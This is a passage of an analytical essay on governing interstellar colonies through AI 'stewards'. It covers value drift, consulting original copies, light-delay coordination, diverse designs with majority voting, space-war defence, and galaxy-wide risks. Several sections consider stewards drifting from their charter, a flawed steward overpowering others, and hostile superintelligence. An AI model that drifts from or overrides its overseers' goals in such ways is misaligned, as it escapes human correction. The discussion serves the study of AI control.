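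Error correction does not protect against changes caused by learning, and a steward has to learn about its colony to be useful. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, new knowledge might shift them. Learning could also change the concepts used to express a goal. A steward that must protect "persons" might learn enough about minds to change which beings it counts as persons.

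The main safeguard is to consult the original AI. Before an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of it, brief each one differently, and have them discuss the case. Verdicts that depended on the order in which the copies heard the arguments would be a warning sign. Copies that had learned little could also question and supervise one that had been learning for centuries. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a paper by MacAskill, compares consulting the original to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

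An institution that still feared drift could keep its AIs away from troubling arguments, stop investigating philosophy, or halt technological progress. These measures might work, but they would produce a poor steward. If the steward at B refused to consider any new argument about the nurseries, it would have to keep its makers' view of them. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that constantly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems may matter morally too.

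They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain that the AIs would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about a million years on Earth, since a society there could stagnate.

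The argument assumes that people can align AI, which is true of stewards by definition, and that the institution has no rival of similar strength. A steward may have no rival within its own system, but it has peers at other stars. Their distance makes one of the paper's recommendations hard to follow. Finnveden and colleagues prefer to have a central source interpret a complex goal and the other AIs follow its interpretation, because AIs that interpret the goal separately may acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. They add that the speed of light limits this approach. A steward at A that referred a hard case to the Sun would wait 20 years for the answer, so it would often have to interpret the charter itself.

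### Same goals, different decisions

Two identical stewards with the same information would make the same decisions. But the stewards at A and B never have the same information, because each hears about events at the other's colony 20 years late.

Suppose the charter forbids any practice that has more than a 10% chance of causing hidden suffering, and both stewards start out thinking it 50% likely that B's engineered children suffer. Each inspection that finds nothing halves the odds. The steward at B has made ten such inspections, which lower its estimate to about 0.1%. Reports of only two have reached A, so the steward there still puts the probability at 20%. The steward at A would ban the nurseries and the one at B would permit them, even though they have the same goals and reason in the same way.

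This disagreement should end when the other eight reports reach A. A disagreement about the meaning of a word may last much longer. Suppose the charter bans slavery. The steward at A has spent centuries among people who think closing off a child's choices is a kind of slavery, while B's people use the word only for forced labour. Each steward has learned from its own people how to apply the word to cases the charter's writers never considered, so the two could exchange all their evidence about the nurseries and still disagree.

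Consulting the original has limited value because its verdict can depend on who briefs it. The steward at A would describe the nurseries in A's terms, and the steward at B would describe them in B's. The two copies of the original might then return opposite verdicts, and checks at each colony might find nothing wrong. Giving both copies one briefing with material from both colonies would remove that cause of disagreement, but each colony would have to wait for the other's material.

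Copies can also conflict because their goals are worded identically. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one human mind might each pursue their own happiness. Similarly, if every steward's goal is to help "the people of this system", one steward will help A get S and another will help B get it. A nightwatchman has less of this problem, since its duties do not favour any particular people.

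### Coordinating by prediction

Stewards that are copies of each other can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. Suppose an unmanned observatory at S stops transmitting. S is 10 light-years from both colonies, so both stewards notice in the same year. Only one replacement is needed. Each steward can ask what an identical mind would conclude from the facts they both have. If old reports show that A has more spare ships, both conclude that A should send the replacement, and A does so without either steward waiting 20 years for a message.

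Now suppose A's shipyard burned down last year. The steward at A knows it can't send a ship, but the news won't reach B for 19 years. The steward at B expects A to act, so it does nothing. If the steward at A reasons that B is relying on it, it can at least ask for help, but its request will take 20 years to arrive.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978), a founding paper on networks of computers, describes the same limit. Before a message arrives, one computer can have information about at most what another was scheduled to do. A superintelligence could predict much more than today's computers can, but probably not the weather at B years ahead or the genes of children not yet conceived, and either could change what happens there. It also could not fully simulate its copy, because the simulation would need as input the events the copy has been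 learning from.

Each steward could make itself predictable to the other by ignoring what the other cannot yet know. For a joint decision, each would start a copy of the original steward and give it only the records that both colonies already have. The copies would give the same answer because they run the same program on the same input. But these records would contain nothing from either colony less than 20 years old, so both copies would still choose A to send the ship, although A has no shipyard. The stewards would agree, but they would not be using the recent local knowledge that is the main reason for having local stewards. This trade-off is reasonable when the facts change slowly, or when it matters only that both choose the same thing, such as a radio frequency.

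### Two amendments that cross

The charter may need to change. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update it, for example after a vote to add a prohibition, or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. News of each amendment takes time to travel, so authorities in different places can amend the charter before learning of each other's changes.

Suppose the charter lets a colony use at most 100 units of energy to launch a probe, and either colony, A or B, may tighten the limit. In year 0, A adopts change X, which halves the limit. In year 5, before hearing of X, B adopts change Y, which lowers the limit by 20 units. The steward at A applies X and then Y, so its limit falls to 50 and then to 30. The steward at B applies Y and then X, so its limit falls to 80 and then to 40. Both stewards have obeyed the charter and received every message, but the colonies now have different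 limits.

As with the two launches towards S, the stewards can't settle this by finding out which change came first, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order. Two events have a definite order only if the first could have affected the second. A network needs its own rule for ordering all other events. In a later note on the 1978 paper, Lamport credits the idea behind it to an understanding of special relativity.

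### A fixed order

Under Lamport's rule, every message carries a number from its sender's clock. Each clock must move forward between events and, when a message arrives, jump past the number on it, so that an effect always has a higher number than its cause. The clocks do not have to show the correct time. Every computer sorts the messages by number and breaks ties by a fixed order of senders, such as A before B, or by a rotating order, which is fairer. All the computers then apply the same changes in the same order and get the same result.

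If the colonies use calendar years as their numbers, X is number 0 and Y is number 5. When X reaches B in year 20, the steward there recalculates the limit as if X had come before Y.

| Year | Event | Limit at A | Limit at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A adopts X | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | B adopts Y | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | News of X reaches B | 50 | 30 |
| 25 | News of Y reaches A | 30 | 30 |

The colonies agree from year 25 on, but B may have launched probes with 80 units of energy before it heard of X, and correcting the limit cannot undo those launches.

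The colonies could avoid this by having every amendment take effect 20 years after its adoption. X would then begin in year 20 and Y in year 25 at both colonies, and each steward would hear of the other's change just in time. No method that guarantees a single order could be faster. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) cites a proof that if all the computers in a network must behave as though changes happened in one order, the time to read a value plus the time to change it must at least equal the network delay. Stewards consult the charter constantly and amend it rarely, so it makes sense to put all the waiting into the amendments, which would then take at least 20 years for A and B and at least 100,000 years for the whole Galaxy.

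The colonies could avoid waiting by accepting a weaker guarantee, called causal consistency. A steward would then never apply a correction to X before X itself, but different stewards could still apply unrelated changes, such as X and Y, in different orders.

A fixed order also depends on every computer staying in contact. Under Lamport's method, a computer carries out a command only after it has received all earlier commands from the others. If one computer fails, the rest have to stop. With a thousand colonies, a single broken transmitter could block every amendment.

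### Changes that merge

X and Y conflict because halving a number and then subtracting 20 gives a different result from subtracting 20 and then halving. If A had instead adopted a limit of 50 units and B a limit of 80, each steward could enforce the strictest limit it had heard of, and both would end up at 50 whatever order the news arrived in.

Under the CALM theorem (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019, *Keeping CALM*), computers can reach consistent results without coordinating if and only if their program is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. A valid proof that an experiment is dangerous remains valid whatever else a steward hears, so the steward can act on it immediately. But a steward can be sure that nobody has claimed S only after hearing from everyone who could have, because a claim may already be on its way.

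Charters that only add prohibitions would therefore be easy to keep consistent, but if A banned something harmless, no one could ever lift the ban. Amazon's shopping carts suggest a partial solution. Servers that receive additions and deletions in different orders could disagree about what is in a cart, so they keep a separate list of deletions, which also only grows. Stewards could keep a list of repealed rules in the same way. In Amazon's design, the checkout still requires coordination, because a change that arrives after the customer has paid comes too late. Stewards would likewise need to coordinate before launching a probe, because a ban that arrives after the launch can't stop it.

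Votes can also merge to some extent. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example of three voters who choose between two candidates and can't change their votes. Once two have voted for the same candidate, the result is final, whatever the third does. But closing the polls early excludes ballots that have not yet arrived, and nothing that happens later can correct this. If an amendment needed a majority of a thousand colonies, a steward could enforce it as soon as 501 votes in favour had arrived. It could not declare the amendment defeated until it had 500 votes against, unless the colonies had agreed on a deadline.

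### Waiting for every answer

The colonies could also require consent. A would propose X and keep the old limit until B replied, which would take 40 years. Across the Galaxy, a proposal and its reply would take 200,000 years. Requiring consent gives every lineage a chance to object before it is bound, which neither sorting nor merging does. But the old rule stays in force until the replies arrive. That delay does little harm if the proposal concerns launch energy, but it could be disastrous if the proposal would ban an experiment that B is about to run.

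A group can agree without a reply from every member. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, describe networks in which every message arrives within a known time, as it might between stars if the equipment were reliable. Members of such a network can always reach agreement even if some of them stop working, but they need one more round of messages than the number of failures they want to survive. Surviving nine failures takes ten rounds, which is about 200 years if the most distant colonies are 20 light-years apart, or about a million years if they are on opposite sides of the Galaxy.

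### Consistency or a timely answer

According to the CAP theorem, if a network can lose messages, no system on it can guarantee both that every request gets a response and that all the responses are consistent with each other. Eric Brewer proposed the theorem in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch later proved a version of it.

Suppose amendments take effect at once, and in year 3 someone at B asks permission to launch a probe with 70 units of energy. The launch is illegal if A adopted amendment X in year 0, and legal if A did nothing. The steward at B has received the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which is true. It can either answer and risk being wrong or make the applicant wait.

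Strictly speaking, the light delay does not divide the network, because the news of X reaches B in year 20. Kleppmann points out that the theorem sets no time limit for a response, so a steward that waited 20 years and then answered correctly would still count as available. But Gilbert and Lynch note that in most real systems a sufficiently late response is as bad as none. A 20-year delay may be acceptable for a launch planned centuries ahead, but for a decision about an epidemic it is effectively the same as having no contact.

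Stewards can favor speed for some decisions and agreement for others. Gilbert and Lynch describe online shops that risk occasional errors in customers' carts to avoid delays, but insist on consistent billing records. A steward could likewise decide at once how to treat a local disease, but forbid a risky physics experiment until every colony has had time to send a warning.

The right choice can also change over time. An airline can sell seats from slightly outdated records while the plane is nearly empty, but it needs current records to sell the last few. Similarly, lineages could claim stars without consulting each other while most were free, since two claims would rarely conflict. As free stars became scarce, the lineages would have to wait for each other's answers more often.

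### One design or several

Error correction also preserves any flaw in the original steward. If all the stewards are identical, they could all fail in the same way, and consulting the original would not help. Forethought suggests building stewards with very different designs that enforce the same policy, but acknowledges that using more designs raises the chance that at least one has a flaw.

Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and each design runs an equal share of the star systems.

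| Number of designs | Chance that all fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 5 | One in ten billion | 4.9% |
| 10 | One in 10²⁰ | 9.6% |

The expected share of systems with a flawed steward is 1% in every row. Using more designs makes it less likely that every system has a flawed steward, but more likely that at least one does. If a failure harms only the systems where it happens, five designs are much safer for humanity as a whole than one. But if one failed steward could let a colony destroy everyone else, five designs make that disaster almost five times as likely.

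These figures depend heavily on the flaws being independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published tests of 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Designers of stewards might also share a mistaken theory or misread the charter in the same way. If half of each design's 1% risk came from a flaw that all five shared, the chance that all five would fail would be about 0.5%, instead of one in ten billion. Stewards with different designs would also find it harder to coordinate by predicting one another, since they would have no common original to consult.

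Each system could instead run all five designs and decide by majority vote among them. If their flaws were independent, the chance that at least three of the five were flawed would be about 1 in 100,000. This would greatly reduce both the risk that every system fails and the risk that any does. The vote would still fail if the designs shared a flaw, or if one flawed steward became strong enough to overpower the other four.

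## Whether one lineage can harm the others

A failed steward at B endangers A only if something B does can hurt people 20 light-years away. B might attack A, or start something that spreads by itself and destroys both colonies. A partition can survive war if each lineage can defend its own territory, but no border would stop a disaster that spreads at the speed of light.

### War between galaxies

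In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published the most detailed argument that attackers would lose, which Wiblin (2026) retold in a podcast episode. Millidge imagines a war between Andromeda and the Milky Way in which each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has discovered every useful technology, but nothing can travel faster than light. He expects the war to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it.

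The attacker's fastest weapon would be light. Lasers all over Andromeda could fire at one planet-sized target with a combined power that Wiblin puts at 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few milliseconds. The victims would get no warning, because no signal could outrun the beam. But the attackers see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so they would have to predict the target's position five million years ahead. They could do this for stars and planets, but not for a habitat that fires its engines at random. Careful defenders would therefore draw the hydrogen out of their stars and live in billions of mobile habitats.

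A solid projectile can search for targets as it gets closer and correct its aim. At nine tenths of light speed, it needs no explosive. However, it is slower than light, so a defender who saw it leave Andromeda would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The defender could make it miss without destroying it, by burning off its sensors and pushing it sideways by more than its engines can correct. Space is so empty that a projectile that misses will probably never hit anything.

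An invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives, which makes it the weakest of the three. If its exhaust leaves at 3% of light speed, braking from a tenth of light speed takes about 27 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, and the attacker has to accelerate all that fuel first. During braking, the exhaust also points at the defenders and glows for thousands of years. The surviving attackers would face an established civilisation, with their supplies 2.5 million light-years away.

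Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain. The exceptions are attackers who hate their neighbours enough to ignore the loss, and victims who still live on planets or around stars because they did not expect a war.

### Objections to the argument

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review of Millidge's essay, accepts the conclusion but disputes several of the steps. One objection is that laser beams spread. A mirror of width D focuses light of wavelength λ at distance L to a spot with a radius of about

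r = 1.22 λL/D.

A mirror 1,000 km wide in Andromeda, focusing infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, would produce a spot 29 million km in radius. According to the review, a spot a few hundred kilometres wide would require a laser at least a hundred times as wide as the Earth's distance from the Sun, but its own formula gives a width about equal to that distance. Many small lasers placed around one star could cover that width, so the objection rules out only a single-mirror version of the weapon.

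The same review argues that deflecting a projectile takes more than a small push. Suppose a million-tonne projectile approaches at nine tenths of light speed, and the defenders start pushing it when it is a light-hour away. They have 4,000 seconds to move it 100 km, so they must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres a second. The review puts the energy required at about 10²⁰ joules, roughly the world's annual electricity use. But the attacker had to give the projectile about 10²⁶ joules, so even on the review's figures, deflection takes about a millionth as much energy as the launch, though the defender also needs resources to find the projectile and tell it apart from decoys.

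More seriously, Millidge assumes the two sides are equal. Readers of Wiblin's episode pointed out that a civilisation with a billion years' head start might send more projectiles than its victim could deflect. Others asked about camouflage and sails that brake without a bright exhaust. One compared the argument to early expectations that aeroplanes would behave like boats in the sky. The analogy is a fair warning about any forecast of mature technology, but it doesn't show whether new inventions would help attackers or defenders.

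Jordan Stone argued in 2025 that for every defence there is eventually a more powerful weapon, and that a self-replicating probe could study a defender and redesign itself. In a 2026 sequel, Stone instead expects basic physics to give defence the advantage, although by an unknown margin.

### War between neighbouring stars

A and B are 125,000 times closer together than the two galaxies, which helps the attacker. The table compares the two cases, assuming a mirror 1,000 km wide and ignoring the pull of nearby stars.

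| | Andromeda to the Milky Way | A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the aiming information when a beam arrives | 5 million years | 40 years |
| Radius of the beam's spot | 29 million km | 230 km |
| How far a habitat strays if it changes speed by 1 metre a second | 160 billion km | 1.3 million km |
| Warning of a projectile at nine tenths of light speed | 280,000 years | 2.2 years |

The width of the beam's spot and the distance the habitat could have wandered both grow in proportion to the distance between attacker and target, so the attacker has to search about 30 million spots in both cases to be sure of hitting the habitat. But the light is about 16 billion times as concentrated between A and B as it would be between galaxies. Leaving engineering limits aside, if A put the whole output of a Sun-like star through such mirrors, it could search all 30 million spots in about eight hours, with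 enough energy in each to vaporise tens of metres of steel. If the habitat changed its speed by a kilometre a second instead, the search would take about 950 years. B's people could therefore still hide from a beam, but they would need far more fuel than people in another galaxy would.

A planet can't be hidden. A Sun-like star emits enough energy in ten seconds to boil away the Earth's oceans. Projectiles are also more dangerous at this range, because one travelling at 99% of light speed would reach B only ten weeks after the light from its launch.

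Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, but expects defenders to keep a small advantage. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković argues that the defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. He adds that they could destroy their own resources before losing them, and that a plunderer would do better to take one of the billions of undefended stars. These arguments are good reasons to doubt that B could occupy A, but weaker reasons to doubt that B could destroy A, because a beam needs no supply line and an attacker who wants A's people dead doesn't care what happens to their resources.

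Such an attacker would need a motive other than profit. A's people might have one if they came to think that B's nurseries had to be stopped, whatever the sacrifice. Ćirković expects fanatics to send their ideas by radio instead of by fleet, because radio takes far fewer resources, and expects societies to get better at resisting them. Wiblin adds that attackers with a concrete aim could often achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating. Retaliation is another deterrent, since if B kept hidden mirrors in deep space, its counterattack would reach A 40 years after A fired.

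If defence has a large advantage, a partition becomes much more attractive. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three things that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation, or a strong defensive advantage. A lineage that nobody can conquer can safely ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders may be an example. They went on hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the mainland, apparently because farmers could not reach them by sea. A's people could devote themselves to music without fear of losing their star. But Assadi considers it unclear whether the most advanced technology will favour defence.

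Strong defences also make the first division of territory very hard to correct. Wiblin expects a patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it, so a comparatively short period of settlement determines who owns what forever. This would give A and B more to gain from reaching S first, and would make an unfair division between them last longer. A new colony at S would still be vulnerable, because it would have no industry to defend itself with. Defences that keep out B's ships would also keep out a police force sent to stop a dangerous experiment or rescue people from their own lineage.

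### Disasters that spread by themselves

Stone's 2025 essay is about dangers that could destroy a civilisation however many stars it occupied. For each danger, Stone guesses how likely it is to be possible and, if it is, how likely it would be to end a civilisation that filled the Galaxy.

| Danger | Possible at all | Would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines that attack settlements | 100% | 75% |
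| A hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |

The sequel adds faster-than-light travel and ideas that would ruin any society that heard them. Stone admits that most of this is highly speculative. In the sequel, Stone puts the overall probability that such dangers are real at 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

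People might be able to resist the dangers that are almost certainly possible. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to Stone that an advanced civilisation could probably watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they had multiplied enough to win. The outcome would then depend on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and Finnveden thinks defence is more likely to have it. Nothing could stop a bubble of vacuum decay, but nobody knows whether vacuum decay can happen.

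Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% probability that space is in a state that could decay. Six answered 50%, often to say that they had no idea. The next question was how likely it was that some technology, however advanced, could trigger the decay if decay were possible. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%. Some argued that the extreme heat of the early universe, or some violent event since, would already have triggered it. Five answered 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything that physics permits.

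Stone and colleagues report an average answer of 18.8% to this question, although the individual answers they describe imply an average of at least 25%. Multiplying either figure by 45.6% gives a chance of roughly one in ten that anyone could ever cause vacuum decay. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it is based on guesses from a small group who disagreed strongly. Finnveden also disputes the reasoning behind the highest answers. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

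Ćirković dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy as unreasonable speculation. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This is a good argument against a giant bomb, but not against vacuum decay, which would release its own energy as it spread, so an attacker would only need to trigger it.

### The arithmetic of many lineages

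Suppose that such a danger exists and that 100,000 lineages each have a one in a million chance of setting it off in any century. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given century is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Over a thousand years the risk is about 63%, and over ten thousand it is almost 100%. Stone's main argument is that even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if enough independent lineages take it for long enough.

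Each lineage could meet a reasonable safety standard and the total risk would still be alarming. Ćirković describes a rule of thumb that a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk people can't avoid. The usual benchmark is the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is about one in 100 million a year, or one in a million a century. Each of the 100,000 lineages would be right at this limit, but together they would expose everyone to 100,000 times as much risk.

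More colonies protect against local disasters. The philosopher Toby Ord expects settlement to make humanity safer at first and less safe later. Suppose each colony has a 10% chance per century of dying out from a local cause such as a plague, and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. With a single colony, the risk of losing all of humanity is about 10% a century. With six colonies, it falls to its lowest point, about 7 in a million, because all six are very unlikely to die out in the same century. With 100,000 colonies, it is back to about 10%.

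These figures depend on the danger being real, on the lineages' chances being independent, and on those chances staying the same. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster within 1,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Danger real, chances independent and constant | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Only a one in ten chance that the danger is real | 6% | 10% |
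| All lineages always act alike | 0.001% | 1% |
| Each lineage's chance halves every century | 18% | 18% |

The total risk can't exceed the chance that the danger is real. If that chance is one in ten, the risk of losing everything is at most one in ten, which is far from near-certain but still an excellent reason to take precautions.

Lineages would all act alike if, for example, identical stewards made the relevant decisions from the same information. In that case, 100,000 lineages would be no more dangerous than one. In the sequel, Stone considers this one of the more practical remedies, and also hopes that advanced civilisations will reach the same moral conclusions. They would need to agree on little beyond leaving the universe intact.

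Each lineage's chance of causing a disaster might fall over time as people learned which experiments were dangerous. That would prevent accidents but not deliberate acts, and Stone thinks the most likely culprit is someone who wants to end suffering on a vast scale by ending everything. Better knowledge of physics would make such a person more capable. The number of lineages could also grow, and if it doubled every century from 100,000, the chance of disaster would pass 50% in about 300 years.

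Dividing the stars among the lineages would give them little protection against a danger of this kind. Lineage A could own its stars outright, defend them perfectly, and still be destroyed by an experiment at B. To prevent this, the lineages would need something like a guard at every settled star. If physicists showed that no experiment could do such damage, the case for putting a guard inside every colony would be much weaker.

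### Waiting before leaving

Stone concludes that nobody should leave for another star until a system of government is ready to go with them. The system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, recognise every route to catastrophe, detect anyone taking one, and be impossible to overthrow. Stone says that some of these conditions basically describe God, and admits that the result sounds authoritarian. Finnveden is more optimistic, because interstellar settlement is so slow and difficult that very capable AIs will probably exist first. They would have plenty of time to find a solution, such as AI monitors that travel with the settlers. Stone still worries that people will launch in a hurry anyway.

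A hasty launch might be reversible. Settlers who left the Sun for B at a tenth of light speed would take 150 years to get there. A nightwatchman that left a century later at nine tenths of light speed would arrive 33 years before them. But if the first ship also travelled close to light speed, nothing could overtake it.

Torres wants to wait much longer. The *Futures* article that the Nautilus essay grew out of concludes that every second of delay is highly desirable and that longer delays are better. Taken literally, this advice would keep humanity at home forever. The argument rests on Torres's expectation of endless war between lineages that no Leviathan could police, so it is weaker if colonies can defend themselves.

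In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that governments would be tempted to ban distant settlement or control it tightly. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, which would manage problems such as overpopulation, economic competition and changing values. Independent colonies could undo all of this, since they could grow without limit, abandon the old values and eventually outcompete the people at home. Hanson thinks the struggle between the authorities and those trying to leave could become the main ideological conflict of the future. The rebels would have a large advantage, because a single group that escaped and kept expanding would defeat the ban.

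The arithmetic that makes settlement look dangerous therefore also applies to the ban. If there were a 1% chance in each century that someone escaped, the chance of an escape within 10,000 years would be 63%. A commenter on Hanson's essay points out that people escape even from North Korea, and asks what sort of tyranny could prevent every escape forever.

Permanent confinement would also have enormous drawbacks. The *Nautilus* essay itself mentions an estimate by Ćirković that 10⁴⁶ people a century could live in the supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. Ćirković adds that a humanity confined to one place will eventually die in some natural disaster, and that other species with their own values may settle the Galaxy instead. Hanson argues that a civilisation that had banned expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had not.

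A limited delay would lose much less. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose one part in five million. The traditional estimate of the chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity in that time is about 0.001%. Man-made dangers at home could be much greater, but a steward in the Solar System would be hours away from most of them rather than decades. If a thousand years of preparation lowered the risk of a galaxy-wide disaster by even one percentage point, the wait would be well worth it.

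Delay would be especially useful to people considering a partition, because a mistaken partition would be harder to undo than a mistaken decision to send nightwatchmen. If founders began with a partition and later discovered a galaxy-wide danger, they would have to persuade every well-defended lineage to admit a guard, and one refusal might leave everyone at risk. Founders could tell nightwatchmen to stop looking for such a danger if they learned that it didn't exist, provided the charter allowed this.

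### Isolation by the expansion of space

Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the space between groups is expanding faster and faster. If this continues, each group will eventually be so far from the others that not even light can cross between them. Assadi expects this to happen in tens of billions of years, though the nearest groups will take longer. Light that leaves the Milky Way today can never reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light-years away. The Virgo Cluster is about 54 million light-years away. In the far future, distances between groups will double roughly every 12 billion years, so the cluster will pass out of reach in about 100 billion years.

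After that, the groups would stay separated without guards or a treaty. But this comes far too late for most of the dangers in Stone's essay. A hundred billion years is a billion centuries. For 100,000 lineages to have a 99% chance of getting that far without a disaster, each could have at most a one in 10 quadrillion chance of causing one in any century.

People who travel far enough could be isolated much sooner. A reader of Stone's essay suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would soon be safe from each other's disasters. Another replied that speeds don't simply add under relativity, so two probes leaving in opposite directions at 70% of light speed separate at only 94% of light speed, as measured from either one. Without the expansion of space, running away doesn't work for long. A probe at 99% of light speed with a 10-light-year lead would survive about 1,000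 years before a bubble caught it.

If two lineages settle galaxies in opposite directions, each more than about 6 billion light-years from Earth by today's distances, the universe will have expanded too much by the time they arrive for light ever to cross between them. Neither could ever harm the other, so a partition between them would be safe from the day they landed. Neighbours in the same group of galaxies could still destroy either lineage.

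## Whether a lineage may be left to do wrong at home

Colony B designs the children in its nurseries to want particular jobs. This threatens nobody at Colony A, and the children grow up to be content with those jobs. A's people still want a steward to stop the practice, because it closes off the children's choices.

B's people could make a similar complaint about A. At A every child must choose a way of life, and some choose badly and spend decades in work they dislike. To B's people, who have never disliked their work, this might look needlessly cruel. A policy that lets a steward act on A's disapproval of B therefore needs some reason why the steward should not also act on B's disapproval of A.

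A steward could never interfere, enforce a minimum standard, guarantee a right to leave, or hold every lineage to one morality. The table applies these policies to the nurseries and to the torture of prisoners, which B does not practise but another lineage might.

| Policy | Nurseries | Torture of prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Allowed | Allowed |
| Floor of protections | Allowed, unless the floor covers such engineering | Stopped |
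| Right to leave | Allowed, but anyone who asks may go | Allowed, but prisoners who ask may go |
| One morality for all | Depends on the morality | Stopped, if the morality condemns torture |

A charter can combine bans on particular practices with a right to leave. The rules for space in *AI 2040* forbid slavery and torture, and one of the scenario's defenders suggests adding some kind of right to leave.

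### Toleration and its critics

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further than most philosophers in defending groups like B. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares a free society to a sea with many islands, each under its own authority and none entitled to rule the others. People may form whatever associations they like, and their main protection against their own association is the freedom to leave it. Kukathas bases this on freedom of conscience, because he thinks forcing people to live against their own idea of what is right gravely harms them. In a 1997 essay, he accepts that this means tolerating communities that leave children illiterate, arrange marriages, refuse medical care and punish cruelly.

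Kukathas also distrusts any authority strong enough to correct every community, because it can impose its own errors on all of them. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, and many of the officials responsible believed they were helping.

Kukathas would probably leave B alone as long as nobody stopped its people from leaving. He discusses Fatima, a Muslim mother married to a Malaysian fisherman, who has never seriously considered another life. He thinks she is free if she can live by her conscience, even if she never chose her way of life. B's reactor workers also live by their consciences without having chosen their way of life. But they were designed to be unable to question it, whereas a quarrel or a book might still lead Fatima to question hers. It is less clear that respect for conscience has to extend to a conscience that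 somebody else designed.

Susan Moller Okin objected to this kind of toleration on behalf of groups' weaker members. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) argues that group rights often strengthen the men who already run a group. Okin's 2002 article on the right to leave argues that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to, because girls in many traditional communities get less schooling than boys, marry earlier, and learn from childhood to put others first. Okin also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between accepting her subordination and losing her family and culture.

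Okin's diagnosis fits B better than it fits any community on Earth, because B shapes its members' wish to leave as well as their means of leaving. She wanted governments to consult a group's less powerful members, particularly young women, before granting it special rights, because older women often help enforce the group's rules. This remedy fits B badly, because the youngest reactor workers would praise the system to a steward as warmly as their elders do.

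In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argues that liberal peoples must accept some nonliberal societies, which he calls decent, as equals. A decent people does not attack others, and it secures basic human rights, including subsistence and freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation. Its government consults every group, and its officials must take dissent seriously and reply to it. A decent people also helps those who want to emigrate. Rawls's invented example, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions and lets their members serve in the army. Rawls allows other peoples to impose sanctions on a state that violates human rights and, in grave cases, to intervene.

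On a literal reading, B could pass Rawls's test for decency. It attacks nobody and forces nobody into an occupation. If it holds meetings where reactor workers can complain, it consults them too. But Rawls wanted consultation so that dissenters could get the law changed, and B has engineered its workers not to dissent. Whether B is decent then depends on whether designing a person to want a job counts as forcing the job on them, which Rawls had no reason to consider. If B is decent, A should not impose sanctions. Rawls even thought that liberal governments should not offer decent peoples subsidies to become more liberal, although private citizens could raise money for the cause.

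### Leaving B

Kukathas's theory depends mainly on the right to leave, which distance makes nearly impossible to exercise. Nobody who boards a ship at B will survive the 200-year voyage to A unless people live for centuries or sleep through the trip.

For people who want to leave B, the practical option is a separate habitat near B's own star. A ship travelling at 100 kilometres a second covers ten times the distance between the Earth and the Sun in just under six months. The steward could keep such a habitat open and guarantee its air, energy and safety. Kukathas himself wrote in 1992 that a real freedom to leave depends above all on a wider society willing to take people in. B has no wider society within reach, so the charter would have to provide for one.

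The steward would also have to decide what people may take with them when they leave. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony after changing their religion had no claim to its property, because members own everything in common. Leaving with nothing would be more dangerous for a space colonist, who would soon run out of air, than for someone leaving a farm, who can look for work in the next town.

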